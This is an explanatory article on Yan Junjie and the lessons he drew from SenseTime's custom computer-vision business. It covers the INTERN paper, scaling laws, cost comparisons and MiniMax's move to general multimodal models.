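# Yan Junjie on the lessons of SenseTime's computer-vision business

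## Yan Junjie, SenseTime and the computer-vision business before 2022

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰, born 1989) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder, chairman and chief executive of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that builds general-purpose AI models, each a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Before MiniMax, Yan spent more than six years at SenseTime, then the largest supplier of computer-vision software in China. Computer-vision software extracts information from images and video, such as whose face is on camera or whether there is smoke in a factory. MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Yan said at a partner event on 6 December 2026 that MiniMax had grown from a large-model company into a provider of AI infrastructure as well, according to 东方财富网's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026).

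Interviewers and commentators often explain MiniMax by pointing to what Yan saw at SenseTime: a separate model for each use, models that worked poorly in new settings, and income from one-off projects. Some parts of this explanation come more directly from Yan than others.

Yan comes from Xiayi, a county in Henan province, and took a mathematics degree at Southeast University in 2010. His official biography, in MiniMax's *Management Team*, lists a doctorate from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2015, postdoctoral research at Tsinghua University, and the posts of vice president and deputy head of the research institute at SenseTime. He first joined SenseTime as an intern during his doctorate, according to 程 and 王 (2026) in the Henan Daily profile *了不起的豫商丨让中国人工智能在全球赛道实现突围*. The official biography omits his job as chief technology officer of SenseTime's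 smart-city business group, the post that brought him closest to customers. Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026) lists that job, with more than 700 people under him. *After DJI, SenseTime alumni emerge as a new draw for investors*, from the business site KrASIA, also lists the smart-city post and a team of 700, and credits him with advancing the company's face-recognition algorithms.

Yan left SenseTime in late 2021, within weeks of its stock-market debut on 30 December. Sources disagree on when MiniMax began. The newsletter Turing Post dates its registration to December 2021. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* gives 2022, as does *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, by the Global Times reporter 杨. The dates would be consistent if the company was registered in December and started work in the new year. Yun Yeyi, now MiniMax's chief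 operating officer, stayed at SenseTime until January 2022, and MiniMax raised its first formal funding round early that year.

Three of MiniMax's four executive directors had worked at SenseTime: Yan, Yun and Zhou Yucong, who leads research on visual models. An early employee quoted by KrASIA said that MiniMax borrowed heavily from SenseTime and from the search company Baidu, where Yan had once been an intern, when it set up its technical teams, evaluation methods and data labelling.

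### What SenseTime sold

Tang Xiao'ou and other members of the Multimedia Lab at the Chinese University of Hong Kong started SenseTime in 2014, according to *The Hong Kong IPO of the biggest AI company in Asia*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. By mid-2021 the company had more than 5,000 employees, about two thirds of them scientists and engineers, and had supplied software to over 2,400 customers.

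The company divided its business into four lines. The percentages below are shares of total revenue.

| Business line | Customers | Typical uses | 2018 | 2020 | First half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Business | Property managers, factories, railways, power grids, banks | Access control, site safety, quality control | 46.1% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Smart City | Mainly municipal governments and their departments | Traffic accidents, fire and smoke, illegal parking, road damage | 28.6% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
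| Smart Life | Makers of phones, apps and games; healthcare | Camera enhancement, augmented-reality effects, diagnostic aids | 17.8% | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Smart Auto | Car manufacturers | Driver assistance, in-cabin monitoring | 7.5% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

City work, Yan's line of business, grew faster than SenseTime's other lines over these years. The number of cities using SenseTime's platform rose from 21 at the end of 2018 to 119 in June 2021 and, by SenseTime's count, 140 by the end of that year. The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO* noted the resulting dependence on urban monitoring projects and government clients. The half-year figure may be misleading because revenue from cities arrived unevenly. Cities accounted for 26.9% of revenue in the first half of 2020 and 39.7% over the whole year.

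The four business lines also worked differently. A phone maker licensed software and shipped it on millions of identical handsets, and by mid-2021 SenseTime's software ran on more than 450 million phones. Each city had its own cameras, streets, departments and computer systems, and the software had to fit all of them. Yan's management experience was with city customers, so his later remarks about the old business may apply better to city contracts than to phone software.

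### Training a vision model

A vision model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the colour values of the pixels in an image and returns an answer, such as the probability that the image shows smoke.

Training sets a model's parameters. The dominant method in commercial systems of the 2010s starts with images that people have labelled with the right answer, such as "smoke" or "steam from a kettle". A program runs each image through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

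Engineers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of the training set, because a model can do very well on pictures it has already processed and fail on new ones. Generalisation is how well the model performs on data, settings or tasks that differ from those of its training. Someone must also choose a threshold for raising the alarm. A low threshold catches more fires but also causes more false alarms, such as those set off by kettles.

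Labels cost money because people have to make them, and images of rare events are scarce. A city may have thousands of hours of video of ordinary traffic but almost none of a road caving in.

### How a typical job ran

A SenseTime job began with a scenario (*changjing* in Chinese), meaning one concrete use in one setting. For example, the operator of the West Bund, a business district along 8.4 kilometres of Shanghai's riverfront, wanted to look after a large open area with heavy foot traffic and no controlled entrances. Its patrols found damage too slowly. SenseTime built a digital replica of the site and supplied models to monitor more than 6,800 trees, street lamps, paths and other items. When a model detected damage or theft, the system raised an alert and sent out staff.

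When SenseTime entered a new type of scenario, it usually worked with what it called a launch customer. This was typically a market leader with deep knowledge of its industry and plenty of images to train on. The work then went roughly as follows:

1. SenseTime gathered images and video. Some came from the customer, some from outside vendors and public datasets, and some from its own staff, who went out and filmed streets and objects.
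2. Annotators labelled the material. Under SenseTime's rules, images from customers came with a time limit set by the customer's authorisation, after which the company had to destroy every copy.
3. Engineers took whatever suitable models the company already had and trained new ones for the missing functions.
4. They compressed the models so that these would run on the customer's chips, which could be any of more than 100 types.
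5. SenseTime installed the software on the customer's servers or devices and connected it to cameras and existing computer systems. Subcontractors did some of the basic installation and maintenance.
6. Maintenance and upgrades followed, and with luck an order for further models.

Because of the time limit in the second step, SenseTime could not permanently keep the pictures from every job for use in later ones, although it could offer the finished product to other customers.

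SenseTime's prices depended mainly on the number and complexity of the models, the number and type of connected devices, the hardware required, and the services for deployment and maintenance. A customer who wanted to detect one more kind of event would normally pay for one more model or set of models. SenseTime also sold research and development directly, and charged for it largely by the resources the work consumed.

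SenseTime presented its products as standard platforms with interchangeable modules rather than as bespoke systems. It said that customers could add models without writing code, and that its internal infrastructure had cut the time for developing a model from weeks to hours. It also reported that the average number of models produced per member of its research staff rose by 72% in 2021. These figures show that making a model came to take much less work, but they do not measure the labour of installing models and keeping them working at each site, which varies most between customers.

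The published results of individual jobs have a similar gap. SenseTime said that staff at the West Bund could resolve over 98% of about 200 monthly work orders within 20 minutes. This measures how quickly people responded to alerts, and it excludes damage the models missed, because that damage produced no work order.

### "AI 1.0" and "AI 2.0"

Chinese commentary often calls this kind of business "AI 1.0", a loose label for the commercial AI of about 2012 to 2021, and calls MiniMax "AI 2.0". "AI 2.0" is the older term. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, used it in 2016 for a wide research programme that included crowd intelligence and systems combining people with machines. The investor Kai-Fu Lee helped spread the current meaning in March 2023, when he announced a new company under the name Project AI 2.0. Lee uses "AI 1.0" for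 models that each depend on their own labelled dataset, and "AI 2.0" for large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

The shift from 1.0 to 2.0 was less abrupt than the numbering makes it look. By mid-2021 SenseTime had already trained a vision model with more than 30 billion parameters and was deriving smaller models from it for particular scenarios. The company was still selling computer vision to the same customers, but the idea of basing narrow models on a broad one predated the 2.0 label.

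Yan does not seem to rely on these terms. Neither appears in his answers to 杨 in Global Times, and the profiles in KrASIA and Henan Daily do not quote him using them. KrASIA calls the SenseTime years "the previous AI cycle". Yan divides AI's development into three stages, according to a paraphrase in Turing Post. In the first, before 2022, AI was a component inside other products, such as face recognition in a security system, and its value was limited and fragmented. In the second, models were general enough to support products of their own, like ChatGPT, but still made errors in 20 to 30% of cases. In the third, models reliably outperform the average person and the error rate falls to around 3%. The first stage largely overlaps with "AI 1.0", but it is defined by AI's place in a product rather than by labelled data or contracts.

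### The interviews and their reliability

Most of Yan's public statements are in Chinese, and many reach English readers through summaries or translations of summaries. No full interview transcript from 2023 or 2024 could be found, which leaves a gap in the record for the years when his memory of SenseTime would have been freshest.

The Chinese business outlet LatePost interviewed Yan at length in January 2025. The original text of the interview could not be traced either. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* quotes an interview with Yan from that month, very probably the same one, but the article is an English version of a piece from the Chinese technology site 36Kr. Its quotations are good evidence of what Yan argued, but not of his exact wording.

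In December 2025 Yan appeared on the podcast of Luo Yonghao, a well-known entrepreneur. Their long conversation is the source of several stories now told about him, including his recollection of seeing speech recognition improve steadily with more data in 2014. According to KrASIA, its main themes were the trade-offs of the early period, how models improve with scale, and organising a company without conventional performance reviews. Turing Post translates a few of the remarks. Yan was describing events from more than a decade earlier, and his company went public a few weeks after the podcast.

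The Global Times interview of January 2026 is the most useful for checking because it prints the questions and answers in full. Asked why MiniMax had started with the underlying models rather than applications, Yan replied that the company had fixed three principles on its first day: serve users directly, be international, and let technology lead. The first principle can reasonably be read as a reaction to years of selling to city governments, but this is an inference, as Yan did not mention SenseTime anywhere in the interview. The setting was also friendly, since the state-run newspaper was opening a new series on successful founders, weeks after the share listing.

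Two later pieces add little about the computer-vision business. The Henan Daily profile of June 2026 quotes Yan on talent, the pace of progress and the use of AI in industry, but the account of his SenseTime years is the reporters' own. *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (Zimubang), describes his appearance on a British investment podcast. The host was a manager at Scottish Mortgage, a fund that had bought shares in MiniMax's listing, and much of the conversation was about computing costs and the gap between Chinese and American models.

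Profiles require the most caution because they mix Yan's words with the writer's. Turing Post says of his time at SenseTime, "Vision models were becoming projects, then products, then maintenance work." This is the profile writer's summary of a common criticism, though readers can easily take it for Yan's own verdict. SenseTime did charge for maintenance, so the description has some basis, but the profile doesn't quote Yan to support it.

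## Custom models and weak generalisation

Yan's broadest statement about the older kind of AI is his division of AI into three stages, which Turing Post paraphrases. No recording or transcript of the talk has surfaced, so the wording and even the dates may be the magazine's rather than his.

| Stage | Dates | Role of AI | Examples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before 2022 | A component inside another product | Face recognition in security systems, speech recognition in voice assistants | Not given |
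| Second | 2023 to 2026 | General models that support products of their own | ChatGPT, Midjourney, Character AI | 20–30% |
| Third | From now on | Models that reliably beat the average person | Not given | About 3% |

The first stage, in which AI is a component, covers all of Yan's time at SenseTime. In January 2026, he told 杨 that the reverse is true in the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), when the real product is the model itself.

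Neither remark is about how many models a company has to build. Yan comes closer to that subject in a line that Turing Post quotes: "Enterprise use cases optimize models for narrow, predictable tasks." But he was explaining why MiniMax wanted consumer data, and he did not mention SenseTime. No interview has surfaced in which Yan blames custom models for the limits of SenseTime's business. The best evidence that he saw the problem at the time is a research paper from late 2021.

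### The error rate as a yardstick

Yan measures progress between the stages by models' error rates. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he put the error rate of Chinese models at 60–70% and that of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 30–40%, according to TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years* (2024). He wanted to reach single digits within six months to a year. That target seems to have slipped, since the later three-stage version still has error rates of 20–30% in a period running to 2026.

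Yan did not define the error rate in either account. An error rate depends on the tasks and on what counts as a mistake, and the same model can do well on short translations and badly on long programming jobs. The acceptable rate also varies by task. For face recognition in real use, 5% was far too high. The survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) reports that methods before deep learning reached about 95% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, yet systems in real use still produced many false alarms.

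*MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (汤, 2026) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Under the standard formula for these ratings, the 39-point lead implies that the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Stanford's description of the gap as 2.7% means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Yan still expects the rest of the gap to be hard to close. In November 2026 he told a British podcast that the last 5% might be harder than the first 95%, 字母榜 reported.

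A single error rate is also a poor measure of performance on long tasks. MiniMax's M4 model, released in December 2026, worked for 24 hours and made more than 4,000 calls to software tools to build a desktop browser of about 120,000 lines of code, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026). If any uncorrected mistake ruined the job, the model could make only one such mistake per roughly 5,800 steps to have an even chance of finishing 4,000 steps. At an error rate of 3%, it would have practically no chance. M4 finished because it kept checking its results and repairing the code. Yan's latest figure, given on 6 December, is M4's score of only 50 points on one of MiniMax's own tests, according to 东方财富网. This score cannot be compared with the percentages of 2024.

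### Why a model fails in the next setting

Engineers usually test a model on held-back images from the same cameras and the same weeks as the training images. They can therefore use a good score to predict how the model will do on more images of that kind, but it gives them very little information about how it will do in a different factory.

A model's fixed labels are one obstacle. A typical classification model has one output for each label, and its outputs always add up to 100%. A model with the labels "smoke", "steam" and "clear" has to divide the 100% among those three, even if the problem at the next site is cement dust. To add "dust", engineers need labelled pictures of dust and must retrain at least the last part of the model. The range of SenseTime's business made this worse. The South China Morning Post described uses from unlocking phones to diagnostic tools for X-rays, and labels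 for one don't help with the other.

A change of camera or lighting can make a smoke-detection model fail even when the labels stay the same. Training rewards any pattern that separates the examples, even one unrelated to smoke. If most of the smoke in the training videos drifted past a pale wall by day, the model may depend on the contrast with the wall. A camera that switches to infrared at night removes that contrast, and a higher mounting position, rain on the lens or heavier video compression can also remove it.

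Rare events are difficult to handle because examples are scarce, and also because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost every image is harmless. Suppose a system checks each of 1,000 cameras once a minute, which makes 60,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm, staff receive 60 false alarms an hour. If the rate rises to 0.5% in a new district, they receive 300 and will probably stop looking at them.

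Engineers can retrain the model on pictures from the new site, and this often works. But they have to repeat the labelling and testing, which is why weak generalisation leads to custom models.

*INTERN* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that shows how poorly a narrowly trained model can generalise. The researchers trained one model to classify whole images and another, of the same design, to detect objects and draw boxes around them. They then froze both models and trained only a new output part for each of 20 classification datasets. The classification model averaged 73.7% and the detection model 53.9%. On a dataset of car models, the classification model scored 67.9% and the detection model 8.6%. Learning to find cars had apparently done very little to help it tell them apart. The experiment changed the task but not the camera, so it supports the first of the causes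 above better than the second.

### The INTERN paper

The same paper states the custom-model problem more plainly than anything else published under Yan's name. "We need to train a new model for each new scenario", its abstract reads, commonly from scratch and with large amounts of labelled data. The introduction refers to thousands of models for thousands of tasks.

A Junjie Yan is 24th of the paper's 27 authors, and SenseTime Research is one of their four institutions. According to MiniMax's biography, Yan was deputy head of SenseTime's research institute, so this is almost certainly the same person. With so many authors, outsiders can't tell which sentences or ideas were his. But he put his name to the diagnosis, and SenseTime (2021) announced the work on 17 November that year, weeks before he left.

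The method has four steps:

1. The team trains a model on pairs of images and texts, to give it a broad starting point. For the project they gathered 10 billion images.
2. They train a separate "expert" for each type of task on labelled data. The classification set alone has 36 million images and 115,000 concepts.
3. They connect the experts through modules that pass useful information between them. The result is a single "generalist".
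4. They adapt the generalist to a new dataset with a small amount of labelled data.

The researchers ran the main tests on 26 public datasets: 20 for classification, three for detecting objects, faces or pedestrians, one for outlining objects pixel by pixel, and two for estimating depth. They froze the generalist and trained a new output part for each dataset on 10% of the usual training data. The table compares this with a standard model of the same design that was first trained on the ImageNet photo collection and then given all the usual training data.

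| Test | Standard model, all the data | Generalist, 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, average accuracy | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| Object detection, precision | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| Pedestrian detection, miss rate (lower is better) | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| Outlining objects, overlap with the correct outline | 66.0% | 66.2% |

The generalist's detection results are strong, but its lead in the classification average comes from two datasets: types of aircraft, where it scored 74.0% against 48.5%, and models of car, where it scored 68.6% against 49.9%. Over the remaining 18 classification datasets, the standard model averaged about one percentage point higher. The generalist won on 16 of the 26 datasets overall, but on only half of those for classification. It lost on traffic signs and on house numbers photographed from the street, both of which matter to a company that sells to cities.

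A larger version with about a billion parameters did better. With 10% of the data, it beat OpenAI's CLIP model, which had all the data, on 19 of the 26 datasets. These counts support the claim in the paper's abstract that its models win "in most cases", but not the claim in SenseTime's announcement that INTERN "consistently outperforms" the best models trained on the whole set.

A tenth of the data can still be a lot to label, about 128,000 pictures for ImageNet. Each new task also needed its own output part, so the method still required custom models, though with less labelled data. Because each dataset supplied both the training and the test pictures, a buyer could not tell from the results how well the model would work with an unfamiliar camera.

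Even so, SenseTime was already pursuing generality, at least in vision, when Yan left. The paper contradicts Turing Post's claim that at SenseTime "General intelligence was not part of the plan." In the INTERN announcement, Wang Xiaogang, then head of SenseTime Research, presented the model as part of a trend towards AGI and hoped that it would help industry apply the technology. According to TMTPost, Yan's own duties at SenseTime included developing general intelligence technologies. After he left, SenseTime (2023) released INTERN 2.5, which was built around a vision model with 3 billion parameters, and named driving and robotics as uses.

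### The face-recognition episode

Yan's team at SenseTime reportedly rose from near the bottom of the face-recognition tests to the top in about a year and a half. He is said to have drawn a different lesson from this, which was to choose fundamental changes over small repairs. No first-hand account of the rise or the lesson is known.

Parts of the story have some support. In *A young man from a county town in Henan and his 300 billion yuan*, Lin Wanwan (2026) writes that in 2018 Yan led a short-handed team that built an algorithm called "All for One" and took first place in a bidding process, ahead of its rivals Megvii and Yitu. Lin is a commentator and names no source for the contest.

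In a test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology the same year, two SenseTime algorithms came third and fourth, behind two from Yitu, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018). A bidding process and a laboratory test are separate contests, so both results may be right, but neither shows where SenseTime had started.

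The history of face recognition fits the supposed lesson well. *Deep Face Recognition* describes more than a decade in which most methods dealt with one difficulty at a time, such as lighting, pose, expression or disguise, and none handled them all together. After 2012, deep learning replaced this approach, and accuracy rose sharply.

But this is a lesson about research rather than a complaint about customisation. A team can fundamentally change a single-purpose model, such as one for face recognition, and the improved model will still do only that one thing. If Yan did draw this lesson, it would explain his taste for large technical bets better than it would explain any dislike of custom work.

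Part of the generalisation problem also remains when a model ranks very high in such tests, because it may still need adjusting at each site. A face-recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair as one person if the score is above a threshold. Testers usually fix a tolerable share of false matches and then choose the threshold that produces it, separately for each dataset. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out in *OneFace* that a device in real use has one fixed threshold for every scenario. A threshold that suits office workers at a well-lit gate may let too many strangers through somewhere else.

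### When a general model becomes cheaper

Invented figures can show when custom models become more expensive than a general one. Suppose that a custom model for one scenario costs 1 million yuan, while a general model costs 90 million yuan to build and another 0.1 million for engineers to adapt it to each scenario. For *N* scenarios, the custom route costs *N* million yuan and the general route costs 90 + 0.1*N* million. The costs are equal when 0.9*N* = 90, or at 100 scenarios.

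For 20 scenarios, custom models cost 20 million yuan and the general model costs 92 million. For 500 scenarios, custom models cost 500 million yuan and the general model costs 140 million. A company therefore has a strong reason to build the general model if it gets many small, unusual requests and the model works for most of them, but no reason to if it has a few large customers who all want the same thing.

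The result depends heavily on how long the general model stays in use. If a better one replaces it after 50 scenarios, the company will have spent 95 million yuan instead of the 50 million that custom models would have cost, and will then have to pay for the replacement.

The cost of adapting models may also fall, or pass to outside developers. In a 2025 speech (MiniMax, 2025), Yan said that models could now do basic labelling, leaving people to supervise and to teach reasoning. Outside developers made about 300 new models from H3, MiniMax's video model, within two weeks of its release, according to 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax*. The American company fal.ai trained one of them further to produce a five-second video in three seconds.

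The H3 example also shows that specialised models are still in use. Yan said in the 2025 speech that advanced applications increasingly run on networks of specialised models instead of a single foundation model. He was arguing that no company would monopolise AI, but his observation is also evidence that the field has not simply moved from many models to one.

General models have also not removed the need for industry knowledge. In May 2026 Yan told reporters that MiniMax works with industry experts to break a problem into steps that a model can learn and people can check, as 程 and 王 reported. SenseTime had depended on its launch customers for much the same knowledge. If MiniMax's approach works as described, however, what it learns from one industry goes into a model that other customers also use.

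### SenseTime's case for mass production

SenseTime's answer to the cost argument was that needing many specialised models did not matter if its infrastructure could produce them cheaply enough. The company invested heavily in that infrastructure. According to Fortune (2018), it planned in 2018 to have at least five supercomputers within a year, partly for a service that would process thousands of live video feeds in one system. Yan worked on this effort himself. TMTPost lists building deep-learning toolchains among his responsibilities.

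In the invented example, cheaper custom models greatly raise the break-even point. If a custom model costs 0.2 million yuan instead of 1 million, the general model pays off only after 900 scenarios. If a custom model costs 0.1 million or less, the general model never pays off.

SenseTime has not published a cost per model, so no one outside the company can test the claim directly. The nearest evidence is the 72% rise in models per researcher in 2021. If research labour made up the entire cost of a model, a generous assumption, the cost would have fallen by about 42%. The break-even point in the example would move from 100 scenarios to about 187. This would delay the advantage of a general model, but a general model would still be cheaper for a company with thousands of scenarios.

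Work at the customer's site weakens the case for both routes. Suppose that connecting cameras, setting thresholds and dealing with false alarms costs 0.5 million yuan per scenario, whichever kind of model the company installs. The break-even point stays at 100 scenarios. At 200 scenarios the general route still saves 90 million yuan, but that is 30% of the total bill, down from 45%. If SenseTime made models faster, that would not reduce the 0.5 million either.

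SenseTime's partners also saw the problem as unsolved. When SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory opened a public platform based on INTERN in 2022, the laboratory's assistant director hoped that it would help with "bottlenecks amid project expansion". Wang had said that SenseTime's infrastructure supported INTERN. The company was using that infrastructure both to produce specialised models more quickly and to build the general model that was supposed to reduce the need for them.

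## Why Yan bet on general-purpose models

Unlike SenseTime, MiniMax set out to build general models from the start, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to 字母榜, Yan told a British podcast in 2026 that he had already been sure AGI was worth pursuing but had not known when it would arrive.

The case for this bet has four steps:

1. Narrow models do not add up to general ability, however many a company builds.
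2. A model's performance rises predictably with more data and computing power.
3. A small company should therefore put its effort into one general model.
4. The model itself is the product.

Yan does not set out the whole chain of reasoning in any interview found so far. He does state the last step outright, and he told Yang his reason was that people get intelligence from a model, whether it comes as text, video or a voice. The claim about predictable improvement rests on his recollection, on Luo Yonghao's podcast, of speech recognition in 2014.

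The clearest statement about narrow models comes from Xue (2026), a MiniMax vice president, in the Shanghai Forum talk *SHF2026|Mars Xue*. Xue said that the last generation of AI needed a new model for each new customer or task, while one model now serves everyone, and credited the founder with foreseeing the change. The advice that a small company should build a single model is an inference, and it doesn't fully fit MiniMax, which has always built several.

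Yan's own story about generality concerns his grandfather, who wanted to write a memoir but could not type and struggled to put his memories in order. Yan thought AI ought to be able to help, but at the time it could not. Lin dates the visit to the Spring Festival of 2021, when Yan was still at SenseTime. Speech recognition could have transcribed his grandfather's words, but it could not have turned them into a book. Yan comes closest here to arguing that narrow tools cannot be combined into a general one, though he does not state the conclusion.

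### Speech, Dota 2 and GPT-3

Yan interned at Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning in 2014. He had already published dozens of papers on computer vision, but he had been shaken by AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. He wanted to work somewhere with enough graphics processors (GPUs) to find out how far deep learning could go. By his own account, he could use up to a third of Baidu's GPUs at peak times, and he and another intern came third in the 2014 ImageNet challenge.

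His own projects were on classifying images and detecting objects, according to 字母榜, so the steady gains in speech recognition he remembers were probably other people's work, which he watched from close by.

Yan is also said to cite two later events, the 2019 victory of OpenAI's Dota 2 system and the 2020 release of GPT-3, but no first-hand text of either remark could be found. The two events support different parts of the argument.

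OpenAI's system learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, mainly by playing against itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, says in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro* that it beat the world champions, OG. In an earlier interview, Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Szymon Sidor, who worked on the project, said that the fastest way to improve was usually to scale up algorithms the team already had, and that good engineering was worth more than months spent on "exotic models". The system showed how far a known method could go with enough computing power, but it was still a narrow model that could play only Dota 2.

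GPT-3 was better evidence for generality. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Users could then get it to translate, answer questions or write simple code by typing a few examples, without retraining it. It often did worse than models built for a single task, but one set of parameters handled all these tasks, which a classifier with fixed labels could not do.

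Yan reportedly contrasts an older taste for elaborate mathematics with simple methods that scale. His original wording is also missing, but the remark fits one of his two principles for research at MiniMax, to keep the model architecture and infrastructure as simple as possible. However, MiniMax has not always kept to familiar designs. According to the company, its M3 model, released in June 2026, introduced its own form of sparse attention, which lets a model handle long texts without comparing every part with every other part.

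### The scaling formula

Yan is also credited with the claim that scaling was discovered at Baidu. The best evidence for it is *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues, all at Baidu Research. They shuffled large datasets and cut them into portions, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion, they looked for the best model size, trained the model, and measured its error on the same held-back examples. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

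In every field the error followed a power law:

*E* = *a* × *m*^(−*b*)

Here *E* is the error, *m* is the number of training examples, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers have to measure. The exponent *b* determines how quickly the error falls as the data grows. If *b* is 0.1, ten times the data cuts the error by about a fifth, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. Halving the error would take 1,024 times the data.

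The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents that the Baidu team measured.

| Task | Exponent *b* | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
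| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |

The error measures differ between tasks, so the table is only a rough comparison. Even so, deep learning's progress in speech recognition was some of the most encouraging in 2014, while progress in language was much slower.

The power law holds only within limits. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With a lot of data, wrong labels and real ambiguity still leave some error that more data can't remove. Small models also run out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. Developers therefore have to increase the data and the size of the model together.

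Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the error but left the exponent almost unchanged. This supports the preference for scale over ingenuity, but less strongly than it first appears, because when error falls slowly with more data, a small technical gain can lower it as much as a large amount of extra data would. Changing the training algorithm lowered one language model's error by about 5%, which, at that model's exponent, is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much data.

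Baidu has a good claim to the first broad measurement of scaling across fields, but it was not the first to notice the pattern. Baidu's 2017 paper cites theoretical work from the early 1990s that predicted power laws, and a 2001 study by Banko and Brill whose results on a language task appear to follow one. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 team also reported the pattern in speech before 2017. In 2020, OpenAI researchers popularized the term "scaling laws" with formulas that covered computing power and parameters as well as data.

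Yan told Yang that the field's most important discoveries, including the scaling law, came from abroad. The two remarks may be compatible, since Baidu did much of its speech research at a lab in Silicon Valley.

The Baidu results don't fully make the case for general models. Each model in the experiments did one task and was tested on examples from the same source as its training data, so the curves don't show how well the models would work in a new setting. Image classification also scaled about as well as speech, so the formula alone gave Yan no reason to leave computer vision. GPT-3 gave him a reason because it could take on tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do.

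### A small company on a flat curve

Scaling seems to favour whoever can spend the most, so a start-up that bets on it is competing where its rivals are strongest. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures quoted by 汤.

But a flat curve also limits how much the extra money helps. If a rival turned a 23-fold advantage entirely into 23 times as much data of the same quality, its error would be about 27% lower with an exponent of 0.1. That could decide which model a programmer prefers, but the smaller company would still be able to compete.

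Yan has relied on efficiency to deal with the spending gap. In a July 2025 speech published by MiniMax, he argued that model sizes had barely grown in 18 months because users won't tolerate slow models. He said much of the extra computing power was going into research, where good experiment design and ideas also matter, so companies with less computing power could keep up.

The models made by Yan's own company, MiniMax, have since grown much larger. M2, the text model he was promoting in January 2026, had 230 billion parameters, with 10 billion active at a time. In August, MiniMax told investors that a planned model, M3 Pro, would have about 3 trillion, and that this and more training on long tasks would improve generalisation, according to 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026). M4, released in December, has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active for each token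 (a word or piece of a word), according to MiniMax. That is about 12 times as many parameters as M2 in total, and nearly seven times as many active ones.

Yan's view of computing power as a constraint has also shifted. In January he said that computing power and data were not the bottlenecks, since innovation could get around them. By November he was calling computing power a constant constraint. On 6 December he presented efficiency as a precondition for advancing the frontier as well as a way to save money, the financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported. This last view fits the scaling argument best, because cheaper computation lets a small company move further along the scaling curve for the same money.

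### Text, speech and video at once

MiniMax built models for several kinds of input and output instead of concentrating on one. Xue said that the company had built language, video and audio models from day one, because it defined AGI as an agent that could pass for a human in every form of communication. Yan, however, recalled that the team trained early models for language, images and audio in the first year, which suggests that video came later. The team also built Glow, an app for chatting with virtual companions, to see how the models performed with real users.

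The obvious objection was that a small company should perfect one modality first. Working on three requires separate data and specialists for each, and a start-up that splits its staff among them may fall behind in all three.

Yan replied on the British podcast. He spoke in English, according to Scottish Mortgage's *Invest in Progress*, so the Chinese quotations in 字母榜 are translations. He conceded that MiniMax might have progressed faster early on with one modality. But nobody knew what form the models would take, so the company started in several directions and planned to merge them when the technology was ready. He also argued that several modalities supply richer data, which models need to keep scaling.

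He had given 杨 another reason for optimism ten months earlier. OpenAI began its text research in about 2018 but its multimodal work only in about 2021, so Chinese companies were less far behind in multimodal work. This argument is about competition, and it would hold even if video data did not improve a language model.

By late 2026 MiniMax had only partly merged its models. It describes M3 and M4 as natively multimodal, which normally means a model is trained on images or other media as well as text throughout, though it may still produce only text. The M series focuses on programming and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, while the H series generates video, images and audio. When M4 came out, MiniMax still listed the H3 video model and Speech 2.8 as separate models.

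In November Yan said he wanted to combine the two series in one system. On 6 December, according to Yicai, he described a video model that acts as a visual layer for intelligence and interacts with a language model. This sounds more like two models working closely together than a single model that does everything. Separate models can find users, as developers had downloaded H3 more than 200 million times in four months.

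It is harder to judge whether working on text, video and audio so early was worthwhile for MiniMax. A good test would compare two language models of the same size, one trained with video and audio and the other without. MiniMax does not appear to have published such a comparison.

### Specialised models and industry experts

In the July 2025 speech, Yan predicted that models would continue to differ because their makers align them to different goals, which he listed as reliability, emotional intelligence, imagination and creativity. Alignment here means further training that shapes how a model behaves. The goals can conflict, and more data will not settle which behaviour a user wants. For example, a model has to invent details when writing stories but should never invent a figure when checking invoices.

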